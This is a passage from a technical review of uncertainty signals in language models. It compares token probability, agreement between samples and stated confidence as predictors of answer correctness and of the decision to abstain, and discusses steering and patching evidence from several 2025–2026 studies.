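| MathVista (mathematics) | 0.29 → 0.18 | 0.26 → 0.54 | 0.26 |

We calculated the last column. A regression on both signals explains at least as much variance in correctness as agreement does alone, so agreement's unique share is at least its squared correlation minus that of answer probability. On MathVista, agreement therefore explains at least 26% of the variance in correctness beyond what answer probability explains. This is strong evidence that sampling adds information when the model reasons, at least on some tasks. On the pet photographs, reasoning slightly lowered accuracy and made both signals worse.

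Welch and colleagues also tested why answer probability predicts correctness less well after the model reasons. They took 3,900 OK-VQA questions for which the reasoning contained the final answer, masked every mention of it, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The rank correlation with correctness rose from 0.12 to 0.38, about the same as without reasoning. Masking an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.16. Much of the model's certainty about its final tokens therefore came from having already written the answer. The MathVista results are less clear because masking random tokens was also very disruptive there.

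### How well agreement predicts correctness

A signal can add information to token probabilities and still be weak. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, audited agreement using 265,000 samples that 53 members of a graduate computer science course collected. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 from three models in the GPT-4.1 family. The 394 questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

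The rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, ranging from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. On GPQA, the full GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement but the lowest correlation. It showed strong agreement, with at least 80% of samples giving the same answer, in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those, only slightly below the model's 52% error rate across all GPQA cases. The error rate could be lower for unanimous answers, which are a subset of the cases with strong agreement. Agreement was more useful for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, which was wrong in 42% of all cases but 28% of those with strong agreement.

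Some of the agreement on GPQA came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same across orders for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. Both models also chose the letter D too rarely, whatever answer it stood for. Option probability would have the same problem, so comparing the two signals under a single order wouldn't reveal it.

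The audit provides less evidence on how agreement compares with other signals, because Ding compared them on only 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for verbal confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the 95% interval for agreement ran from 0.05 to 0.57. Verbal confidence was missing for 11 questions. The comparison didn't include the token probability of the answer, so it can't show what agreement adds to it.

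*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of signal, testing 46 measures on three older open models. A score based on contradictions between sampled answers had only weak rank correlations with the probability of the whole answer and the other leading measures. On short factual questions, the contradiction score had an average AUROC of 0.74, against 0.71 for answer probability. On long factual articles, the figures were 0.64 and 0.56. Since both signals are useful and only weakly correlated, each probably adds information, but the paper averages the correlations over all tasks and doesn't fit a joint regression.

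The contradiction score did badly on a third task, detecting claims that a supplied document didn't support. Its AUROC was 0.40, against 0.64 for answer probability. The task's labels were for responses from an existing dataset. Answer probability was measured on those responses, but the contradiction score was computed from new samples, which may explain part of the gap.

### Agreement and hedged language

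Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, compared semantic entropy with how uncertain a model's answers sound. They had another language model rate the doubt expressed in each sampled answer, from a plain assertion to "I don't know", and averaged the ratings for each question. They did not ask the tested model to state its uncertainty as a number. Across four models and three sets of trivia questions, the correlation between this verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy ranged from 0.05 to 0.71. It averaged about 0.3 for the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 0.60 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

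Refusals explain some of the low correlations. If every sampled reply is "I don't know", verbal uncertainty is high, but semantic entropy is low because the replies all mean the same thing. The two lowest correlations, 0.05 and 0.08, came from models that refused to answer 43% and 37% of the questions.

Ji and colleagues argue that a mismatch between the two measures, with high semantic entropy and confident language, predicts hallucinations better than semantic entropy alone. They tested this by entering both measures in a logistic regression for each of the three smaller models:

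| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy | Verbal uncertainty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.721 | 0.797 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 0.712 | 0.623 | 0.757 |
| Mistral 7B, PopQA | 0.660 | 0.711 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | 0.534 | 0.757 | 0.754 |

These are AUROCs for four of the nine combinations. Adding verbal uncertainty to semantic entropy helped in all nine, by between 0.005 and 0.22. The largest gain was for Qwen on PopQA, where verbal uncertainty did just as well without semantic entropy. Ji and colleagues didn't count refusals as hallucinations, so a measure that detects refusals will predict the absence of a hallucination even if it says nothing about whether the model's actual answers are right. Qwen refused 37% of the PopQA questions, which probably accounts for much of that gain. Repeating the regression without refusals would show how much the mismatch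 predicts among real answers. (The later section on combining signals covers other ways of merging agreement with verbal reports.)

### Errors the model makes every time

Sampling can't catch errors that the model repeats in every sample. Drawing more samples doesn't help, and a head trained to predict agreement between samples would have the same weakness.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent when the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. As models improve, checking for agreement may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

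Tan and colleagues then measured how well each signal separated correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and two datasets.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

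The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition. Self-consistent errors have an entropy close to zero, so correct answers can't have much lower entropy and will often have higher. The drop for token probability is more informative, because it shows that a model usually gives high probabilities to the wrong answers it repeats. But the correct answers in this comparison included some on which the samples disagreed. A stricter test of what token probability adds would use only questions on which all the samples agree, and would include both right and wrong answers.

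The number of self-consistent errors also depends on the sampling temperature, which Tan and colleagues set to 0.5. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 0.90 and the right one 0.10. All 15 samples would be wrong 21% of the time at temperature 1, but 83% of the time at 0.5. Some of the errors that are self-consistent at 0.5 would therefore show up as disagreement between samples at a higher temperature, though errors with a probability near 1 would not.

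A second model can catch some self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Ding's results are less encouraging. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 GPQA questions that both got wrong, compared with about 5 expected from their general preferences among the options. The two studies measure different things, since Ding considered only questions that both models got wrong, each with just three wrong options. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all missed the same 6 of 46 questions, and on one of these all four chose D when the key listed B.

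## What verbal reports track once token probabilities are removed

Asking a model how confident it is takes an extra call, which is worth making if the report contains useful information that token probability lacks. The most direct test is the 2026 experiment on reported confidence and commitment, whose regressions appeared as examples in earlier sections. They predict whether each answer was right and whether the model later stood by it.

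### How the experiment worked

The main part used four models that answered without reasoning first: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B. They answered SimpleQA questions with four options and science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro with ten. That makes eight cells, with 500 to 2,000 questions each. Every question went through three steps:

1. The model picked an option and wrote only its number, which allowed the option probabilities to be read directly.
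2. In a new call, the prompt showed the question and the model's previous answer. The model rated that answer with one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", which the analysis converted to values from 0.05 to 0.95. A separate call asked for a number from 0 to 100.
3. In another call, the prompt showed the question and the previous answer again, and the model chose whether to give that answer to the user or abstain. The standard wording urged caution and warned that some questions had no correct option.

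The raw option probabilities were far too extreme, so the experiment calibrated them by temperature scaling. If pₖ is the probability of the chosen option, the calibrated value is:

c = pₖ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

The sum is over all the options, and T is fitted on separate calibration questions. The fitted values ranged from 3.4 to 7.8, which makes the probabilities of the options much closer together.

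With more than two options, this step can also change the order of the answers, because the result depends on how the remaining probability is spread, as it does with sampling temperature. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.90 and its three rivals have 0.033 each. Another has 0.88, with 0.12 on one rival and one in a million on each of the other two. At T = 4, the first falls to 0.43 and the second to 0.60, so the second now ranks higher. The calibrated score can therefore have a different AUROC from the raw one. This may partly explain why calibrated probabilities predicted abstention better than raw ones in a closely related experiment, reported in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). Below, "token probability" means the calibrated value.

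Abstention rates ranged from 6% for Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro to 83% for Gemma 3 on the same questions. In every cell, the model abstained more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. GPT-4o withheld 85% of its wrong answers on SimpleQA, but also 65% of its right ones.

### The decision-truth gap

The decision-truth gap compares how well a signal predicts the two targets:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

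Low confidence should go with abstention, so the abstention AUROC uses the signal with its sign reversed. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.84 for abstention and 0.60 for correctness, a gap of 0.24. Token probability also had an AUROC of 0.84 for abstention, but 0.74 for correctness, a gap of 0.10. Since the two signals predicted abstention equally well, the gap was larger for stated confidence because it predicted correctness less well.

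The confidence labels had a positive gap in all eight cells, from 0.05 to 0.26. The numbers had a positive gap in only one of six cells. The gaps for token probability ranged from −0.06 to 0.14, with a median of 0.02.

A positive gap is weak evidence about what verbal confidence measures, because even a perfectly calibrated estimate of correctness can produce one. Suppose a model's stated confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is perfectly calibrated, so answers with a confidence of 70% are right 70% of the time. Its AUROC for correctness is 0.83. If the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%, the AUROC for abstention is 1. The gap between the two AUROCs is 0.17, even though stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness. The average gap across all the verbal measurements in the experiment, including the later ones on reasoning models, was 0.16.

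The gap also depends on how strictly the model follows its confidence. If the same model abstained at random with a probability of one minus its confidence, such as 30% at a confidence of 70%, the AUROC for abstention would also be 0.83 and there would be no gap. The small gaps for token probability could therefore mean that the decision to abstain follows token probability only loosely.

### Two accounts and a test to separate them

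A positive gap in the experiment is consistent with two accounts of verbal confidence. In the first, verbal confidence is the model's evidence for its answer plus noise. In the second, it also includes a decision component, which affects whether the model will commit to an answer but is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

The two accounts differ in what should remain of verbal confidence after the evidence is subtracted. The experiment uses token probability as a stand-in for the evidence and residualises verbal confidence on it within each cell. If the first account is right and the noise affects only the report, the residual should predict neither abstention nor correctness. If the second is right, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness. A residual that predicts both would suggest that verbal confidence contains evidence that is absent from token probability.

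The table gives the AUROCs for the confidence labels before and after this subtraction.

| Cell | Correctness, raw → residual | Abstention, raw → residual |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 | 0.56 → 0.50 | 0.79 → 0.73 |
| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 | 0.53 → 0.41 | 0.80 → 0.77 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 0.59 → 0.47 | 0.71 → 0.54 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen 3 | 0.56 → 0.42 | 0.65 → 0.57 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 | 0.63 → 0.58 | 0.69 → 0.65 |
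| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 | 0.63 → 0.40 | 0.78 → 0.64 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.62 → 0.51 | 0.76 → 0.66 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 | 0.65 → 0.53 | 0.69 → 0.63 |

The residual of verbal confidence, after subtracting token probability, has a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness, as the second account predicts. Subtracting verbal confidence from token probability instead gives medians of 0.63 and 0.69. The two residuals predict abstention about equally well and differ clearly only in how well they predict correctness.

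Subtracting token probability removes only 2% to 16% of the variance in the verbal confidence labels. That is enough to account for most of the labels' link with correctness because the link is weak. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, the AUROC is 0.74 for token probability and 0.59 for the labels. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, these correspond to correlations with correctness of about 0.40 and 0.15. The two signals correlate at 0.37, so their overlap alone would give the labels a correlation with correctness of 0.40 × 0.37, or about 0.15, which matches the estimate from their AUROC.

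Logistic regressions that predicted correctness from token probability, the labels and the numbers together lead to a similar conclusion. Token probability uniquely accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variance, while the verbal measures each added a median of 2%. These are shares of a small total, since the McFadden R² was between 0.04 and 0.22. The 2% also leaves out any variance that the labels and numbers both explain but token probability does not. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, token probability uniquely accounted for 82% of the explained variance, so the two verbal measures together could add as much as 18%.

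For abstention, at least one of the verbal measures had a larger unique share than token probability in seven of the eight cells. The best verbal measure varied a lot between models. On SimpleQA, after token probability was subtracted, the labels kept 90% of their above-chance abstention AUROC for Gemma 4 but only 17% for GPT-4o. The numbers kept 10% for Gemma 4 and 52% for GPT-4o. If verbal confidence has a decision component, the format of the question strongly affects how much of it appears in the report.

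### Why some residuals fall below chance

In several cells, the residual's AUROC for correctness is well below 0.5, which would mean that answers with unusually high stated confidence are more often wrong. In the experiment, this reversal is taken as strong evidence that verbal confidence isn't simply additional evidence. Suppression can produce the reversal, but so can a more mechanical cause.

Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to every answer in a large group. The regression predicts higher stated confidence for answers with higher token probability, so within the group those answers get lower residuals. If token probability predicts correctness, higher residuals will predict errors, even though the stated confidence was the same for every answer.

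Gemma 4's numeric reports on MMLU-Pro show this almost perfectly. Of the 296 reports, 292 were 100, and their raw AUROC for correctness was 0.50, as expected from a nearly constant signal. The residual's AUROC was 0.215, close to the 0.21 that would result from reversing the order of token probability, which had an AUROC of about 0.79. The residual's AUROC for abstention was similarly low, at 0.18. Gemma 4's labels on SimpleQA were probably bunched too, since its accuracy of 58% and the labels' ECE of 0.35 suggest an average confidence of about 0.93 on a scale that ends at 0.95.

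Ties lower both AUROCs, so the residual may contain more information about both abstention and correctness than the table suggests. The reversal is therefore poor evidence for the second account. The small unique shares in the joint regressions are better evidence that verbal confidence adds little about correctness, because tied reports can't end up in reversed order there. A signed semi-partial correlation would also avoid this problem.

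### Is token probability a good enough control?

Token probability is an imperfect measure of the model's evidence because it comes from a single prompt and may reflect the order of the options as well as their content. Controlling for it therefore leaves part of the evidence in the residual, as in the earlier example with two readings of one hidden quantity.

In this case, though, leftover evidence should make the residual predict correctness as well as abstention, so it can't easily explain a residual that predicts only abstention. The objection is stronger if the control misses something that makes the model more confident without making it more accurate, as a familiar name among the options might. Such an influence would be indistinguishable from a decision component.

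The experiment also controlled for correctness and, on SimpleQA, for difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly in 20 runs with the options in random order. With controls for token probability, correctness and difficulty, the labels kept 80% of their above-chance abstention AUROC for Gemma 3, 90% for Gemma 4, 50% for Qwen and 17% for GPT-4o. Adding difficulty to the other two controls changed these figures by less than two percentage points.

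These controls counter the objection that verbal confidence predicts abstention only because the model abstains on hard questions and wrong answers. They are less effective for the other three models than for GPT-4o, since a question that is easy for GPT-4o may be hard for Gemma. They also don't account for similarities between the rating and decision prompts.

### The rating and the decision share a format

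The rating and decision prompts both show the model its earlier answer and ask it to judge that answer. Token probability comes from a call in which the model has not yet answered. Anything that affects how the model responds to seeing its own answer could therefore raise the correlation between rating and decision without affecting token probability. Psychologists call this a method effect. For example, two questionnaires with the same layout can agree partly because people respond to the layout.

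In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models answered a question, received advice and answered again. They changed their answers 17.2% of the time when the prompt showed their first answer and 33.2% when it was hidden. If this tendency to keep a visible answer is stronger for some questions than for others, it could produce high confidence and commitment on the same questions, regardless of the evidence.

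The standard abstention prompt warned of questions without a correct option, so the model may have abstained because of the warning. With a neutral prompt that omitted it, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%. The labels still had a larger decision-truth gap than token probability in all eight cells, with medians of 0.16 and 0.01, so the relationship doesn't depend on the warning. But the neutral prompt still shows the earlier answer, so it doesn't address the method effect.

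The related experiment by Kumaran and colleagues provides better evidence on this point. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options and then rated their answers with the same kind of labels. Later they were given each question again, with abstention as a fifth option and no mention of the earlier answer. Adding verbal confidence to regressions that already contained token probability, difficulty and features of the question's content raised pseudo-R² by 0.035 to 0.064, and the improvement was significant for all four models.

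In that experiment, the rating also described an answer that the model might no longer prefer. GPT-4o still preferred its first choice among the four real options in 82% of the later trials. A link that persists under these conditions can't come entirely from showing the same answer in both prompts, but it could still come partly from the rating prompt, which did show the answer. Token probability did about as well as verbal confidence in this design. Adding it to a regression that already contained verbal confidence raised the pseudo-R² by 0.031 to 0.087. Some of verbal confidence's larger advantage in the commitment experiment may come from the shared format.

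An experiment could measure the method effect directly by varying whether each of the two prompts shows the answer, then comparing the residual across the four combinations on the same questions.

### Reasoning models and saturated probabilities

The experiment repeated the procedure with four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 235B in thinking mode, Kimi K2 Think and GPT-Oss-120B. The models answered questions from SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro, a hard subset of SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert questions that they answered in free text. The labels' decision-truth gap was positive in 15 of the 16 model-dataset pairs, with a median of 0.16. The rating and decision prompts now included the reasoning as well as the answer, so they had even more text in common.

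Token probability is a much weaker control here because nearly all answers get a probability close to 1. Welch and colleagues used a masking test to trace much of this certainty to the reasoning, an effect they call implicit answer conditioning. In their example, a vision-language model must read a length of 2 inches. As its reasoning converges on the wrong answer, 3, the model gives that answer a higher probability than it did without reasoning. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so length alone doesn't explain the rise. The effect was stronger in a model trained to reason than in one only prompted to.

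To get around this, the commitment experiment cut the reasoning off after 95% of its length and asked for the current answer, but by then the model has often already settled on one. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Gemma 4 26B often settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of the reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. On SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, the average probability of the top option was already above 0.99 at the 95% point. On SuperGPQA, the models had often not yet decided by then, and token probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.52. For that dataset, the experiment therefore measured token probability at the end of the reasoning, where the AUROC was 0.58 for Gemini.

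Token probabilities were available in seven cells. The table gives the AUROC for correctness in each.

| Cell | Verbal confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, SimpleQA | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Gemini, MMLU-Pro | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Gemini, SuperGPQA | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Gemini, HLE | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Qwen, SimpleQA | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Qwen, SuperGPQA | 0.64 | 0.56 |

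Verbal confidence did better in four of the seven. This reverses the pattern for models that don't reason, and it means verbal confidence can add information about correctness when token probability is saturated. For a system built on a reasoning model, this matters more than the near-zero residuals of the other models.

It also means that the residual test can't distinguish between the two accounts here. Verbal confidence kept a median of 87% of its abstention AUROC above chance after correctness and token probability were removed. But removing a control that hardly measures the evidence will leave most of any signal in place, whatever that signal contains.

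The variance shares for these models need even more care. For Gemini on MMLU-Pro, token probability uniquely accounted for 0.3% of the explained variance in correctness and shared another 6.1% with verbal confidence. The experiment's stated conclusion is that verbal confidence already captured nearly all the information token probability carried about correctness. But the total McFadden R² was 0.124, so token probability by itself accounted for only 0.008, even though it had the higher AUROC. A logistic regression on raw probabilities makes poor use of values crowded just below 1, even if their order is informative. Using ranks or log-odds might give token probability a much larger share. Gemini also gave only about 20 wrong answers in this test, so any division of the variance is very uncertain.

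Sampling consistency would be a better control for reasoning models, but the experiment didn't measure it. If verbal confidence still predicted abstention but not correctness after subtracting the vote share, the second account would have much stronger support for these models.

### Readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate?

In the experiment, the residual is interpreted as part of an internal readiness to commit. The same results would also follow if verbal confidence were a sincere but partly mistaken estimate of correctness. Suppose the model's estimate is the sum of its evidence and an error, with equal variances, and token probability measures the evidence perfectly. The model reports this estimate and abstains on the half of the questions where the estimate is lowest. Subtracting the evidence leaves the error, which predicts abstention (AUROC 0.83) but not correctness (AUROC 0.50).

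This account differs from the first only in that the noise enters before the report and the decision, so it affects both. The residual test can rule out noise that affects only the report. It can't distinguish a decision component from an error in the model's judgement, because both influence the decision and neither is related to correctness.

Changing the penalty for errors could separate a model's readiness to commit to an answer from its estimate of whether the answer is right. A higher penalty should reduce the first without changing the second. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied this penalty for ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining earned nothing. On average, answering scores at least as well as abstaining only if the chance of being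 right is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10.

Stated confidence barely changed as the penalty for errors rose from 0.1 to 100, as expected if it estimates correctness. But the models almost never abstained at any penalty, so stated confidence would also have barely changed if it tracked their willingness to answer. For penalties of 10 or more on HLE, the models' decisions matched the best policy given their own stated confidence only 12% to 62% of the time. Stated confidence may predict which answers a model withholds under a cautious prompt and still have little influence on how many it withholds when the penalty for errors is high.

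Models respond better to an explicit threshold. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain if their confidence was below a given percentage, and abstention rose with the threshold, although Gemma 3 needed a reworded prompt. GPT-4o was more cautious than the instruction required. When its calibrated token probability was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. The experiment collected verbal confidence before introducing any threshold, so it can't show whether the reports would have changed along with the decisions to abstain. Asking for confidence again under each threshold would test this. Reports that fell as the threshold rose would suggest that verbal confidence tracks readiness to commit to an answer, while unchanged reports would suggest that it estimates whether the answer is correct.

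## Testing the verbal residual inside the model

Verbal confidence still predicted which answers a model would withhold, even with token probability subtracted. But this correlation between two outputs could be due to similarities between the prompts or some property of the question. To check whether both outputs depend on the same internal state, researchers can change that state while keeping the question and answer fixed, and see which outputs change.

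At every token, each layer of a language model updates a vector of activations, which the computation at later tokens can use. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations at one position. This added vector is usually the average activation for high-confidence answers minus the average for low-confidence ones. Patching replaces the activations at one position with activations saved from another run.

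Three claims need separate tests: the activations contain some information, the model uses it, and it is about correctness. A probe can test only the first. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that a probe could read the count from some last-layer tokens, although patching those tokens no longer affected the answer. Patching middle-layer tokens did change the answer, although probes recovered little of the count there. Steering and patching can show that a model uses the information, but the information may still be unrelated to correctness. For example, steering along a direction could make the model sound more confident whether its answer is right or wrong.

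### Where the model forms its verbal confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, by Kumaran and colleagues, mainly studies Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. The prompt shows a question and the model's earlier answer, then a line break, then a request to rate the answer with one of ten labels. The model reads from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. If steering those activations changes the rating, the model must already have begun to evaluate the answer. The paper calls this cached retrieval, as opposed to computing the confidence only at the final colon, where the model has to write the label.

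The steering vector came from 25 answers the model had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 were correct, so the vector couldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. The patching experiment replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which pushed the rating down to the lowest label, and then restored the original activations at one position and layer at a time.

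| Position | R² of a probe for verbal confidence | Steering | Restoring the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token before the answer | About 0.2 | No effect | No recovery |
| Line break after the answer | About 0.75 | Strongest at layers 21–25 | 24% recovery at layer 25 |
| Next token | Well above 0.2 | No effect | No recovery |
| Colon before the rating | High, but only in later layers | Strongest at layers 30–35 | Nearly full recovery in late layers |

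The model has 62 layers, and the effects at the line break appear in earlier layers than those at the colon, as expected if the model stores its confidence and later retrieves it. At the token after the line break, a probe can decode the confidence, but changing the activations does not affect the rating, so the information is present but apparently unused.

The activations at the line break might describe the answer's content instead of the model's confidence. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues moved the activations from one question to another. The model was still rating the original answer, but its confidence rating shifted towards that of the question the activations came from. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had no directional effect.

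Preventing all later tokens from attending to the answer changed 70% of the ratings. When only the line break could still attend to the answer, 40% changed, so some of the information must reach the rating without passing through the line break.

The last token before the answer produces the probabilities of the answer's first token, so if verbal confidence were a plain readout of those probabilities, steering there should have changed it, but it didn't. This null result is weaker evidence against any role for token probabilities, because in longer answers the probabilities of later tokens come from positions within the answer. A null result at one position can also mean that the same information is available elsewhere. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, replacing the line break's activations with an average had no effect, even though patching and swapping them did. Kumaran and colleagues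 attribute this to information spread across the reasoning text.

Results at the same position differ for multiple-choice questions. In their study of abstention, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3's activations just before the answer predicted verbal confidence with an R² of 0.39, of which 0.27 was not explained by token probability. By then the model has processed the options and can already evaluate them. R² was close to zero at the end of the question, before the options. They didn't test whether changing these activations would change the verbal rating.

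### How much of the rating token probabilities explain

To partition the variance in verbal confidence, Kumaran and colleagues used six summaries of the answer's token log-probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together these explained 10% of the variance. The appendix shows that activations at the line break uniquely explained another 38%, so the joint regression explained about 48%. The wording in the main text makes the 38% sound like the total explained by the activations.

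Even 38% may be too low. A separate analysis in the same work gives an R² of about 0.75 for the activations alone, which would put their unique share at about 65% or more. The two analyses set the ridge penalty differently. The variance partitioning fixed it at 1, which is probably too weak for more than 5,000 activation features and 3,000 answers. Overfitting would make the activations look less informative.

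Ratings from two runs correlated at 0.63. If we take that as the repeatability of the ratings, the token-probability summaries explain about 16% of the repeatable variance (0.10 / 0.63), so noise in the ratings can't account for most of what token probabilities leave unexplained. Using token probabilities from an earlier run can't account for it either, because the mean log-probability explained more of the variance in the later ratings (8.4%) than in the ratings from its own run (4.9%).

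The activations have an advantage in this comparison because they come from the same run as the rating, so they can predict quirks that wouldn't recur in another run. This is how their R² of 0.75 can exceed a repeatability of 0.63. Thousands of features can also capture a question's topic, or curved relationships with token probability, better than six summaries can. To separate these possibilities, a researcher could use activations from one run to predict ratings from another, with topic and a flexible function of token probability already in the regression.

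This analysis partitions the variance in the rating, not in correctness. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the extra variance as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But if the model tended to give higher ratings when it saw familiar names, the activations would also predict the rating beyond token probability. On these questions, verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 for correctness, compared with 0.75 for the mean log-probability, so whatever else went into the rating didn't make it the better predictor of correctness.

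### The later decision is readable after the answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* examined the position just after the answer in Gemma 4 31B, using 2,000 four-option SimpleQA questions. One linear probe predicted whether the answer was right, and another predicted whether the model would later abstain. The table compares their best AUROCs with those of a regression on token probability and both verbal measures.

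| Model and target | Probe | Token probability and verbal measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, later decision | 0.94 | About 0.82 |
| Gemma 4, correctness | 0.66 | About 0.66 |
| Gemma 3, later decision | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3, correctness | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The activations therefore contain much more information about the decision than the three confidence readings do, especially in Gemma 3. The Gemma 4 decision probe reached only 0.68 on activations from the end of the question, before the options and the answer, so the question's topic or difficulty can't explain most of the result.

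We should expect a large difference between the two targets, though. The model computes its decision from its own activations, so they could in principle predict it perfectly. Correctness also depends on facts the model may not know. The probe used activations from before the request to decide, but the decision prompt starts with almost the same text, including the question, options and earlier answer. The model would therefore compute very similar activations on its way to the decision.

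### Steering with the token-probability direction removed

To test whether the verbal direction affects the decision, the same experiment built two steering vectors for Gemma 4 from the activations just after the answer. The verbal vector v was the average for the 100 answers with the highest verbal confidence minus the average for the 100 with the lowest. The token-probability vector t used the same procedure with token probability. Removing the part of v that points along t gives:

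v_orth = v − [(v · t) / (t · t)] t

This is residualisation applied to directions instead of scores. In the relevant layers, 31 to 40, the cosine similarity of v and t (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for orthogonal ones) was between 0.35 and 0.48. The remainder kept between 77% and 88% of v's squared length.

The experiment added v_orth at the last token of the decision prompt and tested it on 200 other questions. Steering towards low confidence raised abstention. Steering towards high confidence lowered it only slightly, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on so few questions without steering (about 15%). The token-probability vector with the verbal direction removed also changed abstention.

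This is the best evidence so far that a model uses something related to verbal confidence, beyond token probability, when deciding whether to withhold an answer. However, steering was compared only with no steering, not with a random vector of the same size, so general disruption remains a possible explanation. Disruption should raise abstention whichever way the model is steered. The opposite effects of steering towards low and high confidence therefore count against this explanation, but the effect towards high confidence was small. The method effect from showing the earlier answer in both prompts could also have shaped the steering direction.

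"A" always meant commit and "B" always meant abstain, so another possibility is that steering simply favoured one letter. *The Value Axis* (2026) included a check for a similar problem. Steering made Qwen3 say "yes" more often when asked whether a partial solution to a competition mathematics problem would lead to the right answer, and the same steering made "yes" less common when the question was inverted. Swapping the letters in the abstention experiment would be a similar test.

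An earlier steering result is less useful for separating the signals. In Kumaran and colleagues' abstention study, Gemma 3 abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest low-confidence steering and 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering. But they built the steering vector from the difference in probability between the best real answer and the abstention option. Such a vector should change how often the model abstains, whatever its relation to verbal confidence.

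### When the two directions are nearly parallel

The orthogonalised test covered only Gemma 4. Gemma 3 was left out because its verbal and token-probability vectors were too similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.80 at the layer where the decision was easiest to read. Removing one vector's direction from the other would have left only about 36% of the other's squared length (1 − 0.80²).

If the verbal vector is nearly parallel to the token-probability vector, removing the shared part may leave mostly noise. Suppose 10% of the verbal vector's squared length is estimation error unrelated to token probability. That error makes up 13% of the remainder's squared length at a cosine of 0.48, 28% at 0.80 and nearly all of it at 0.95. Steering also rescales the remainder to a fixed strength, which amplifies the error along with the signal. An effect, or the lack of one, would be hard to interpret.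 Strongly correlated signals cause the same difficulty in a regression, where their unique shares are small and uncertain.

Verbal confidence and token probability had a rank correlation of only 0.32 across the SimpleQA questions in Gemma 3, so the high cosine doesn't show that they are the same signal. Averaging over groups of extreme answers removes much of the variation between individual questions, and two weakly correlated signals can have similar averages. More questions would reduce the estimation error, but it might be better to choose questions on which verbal confidence and token probability disagree.

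### Orthogonal directions can carry correlated signals

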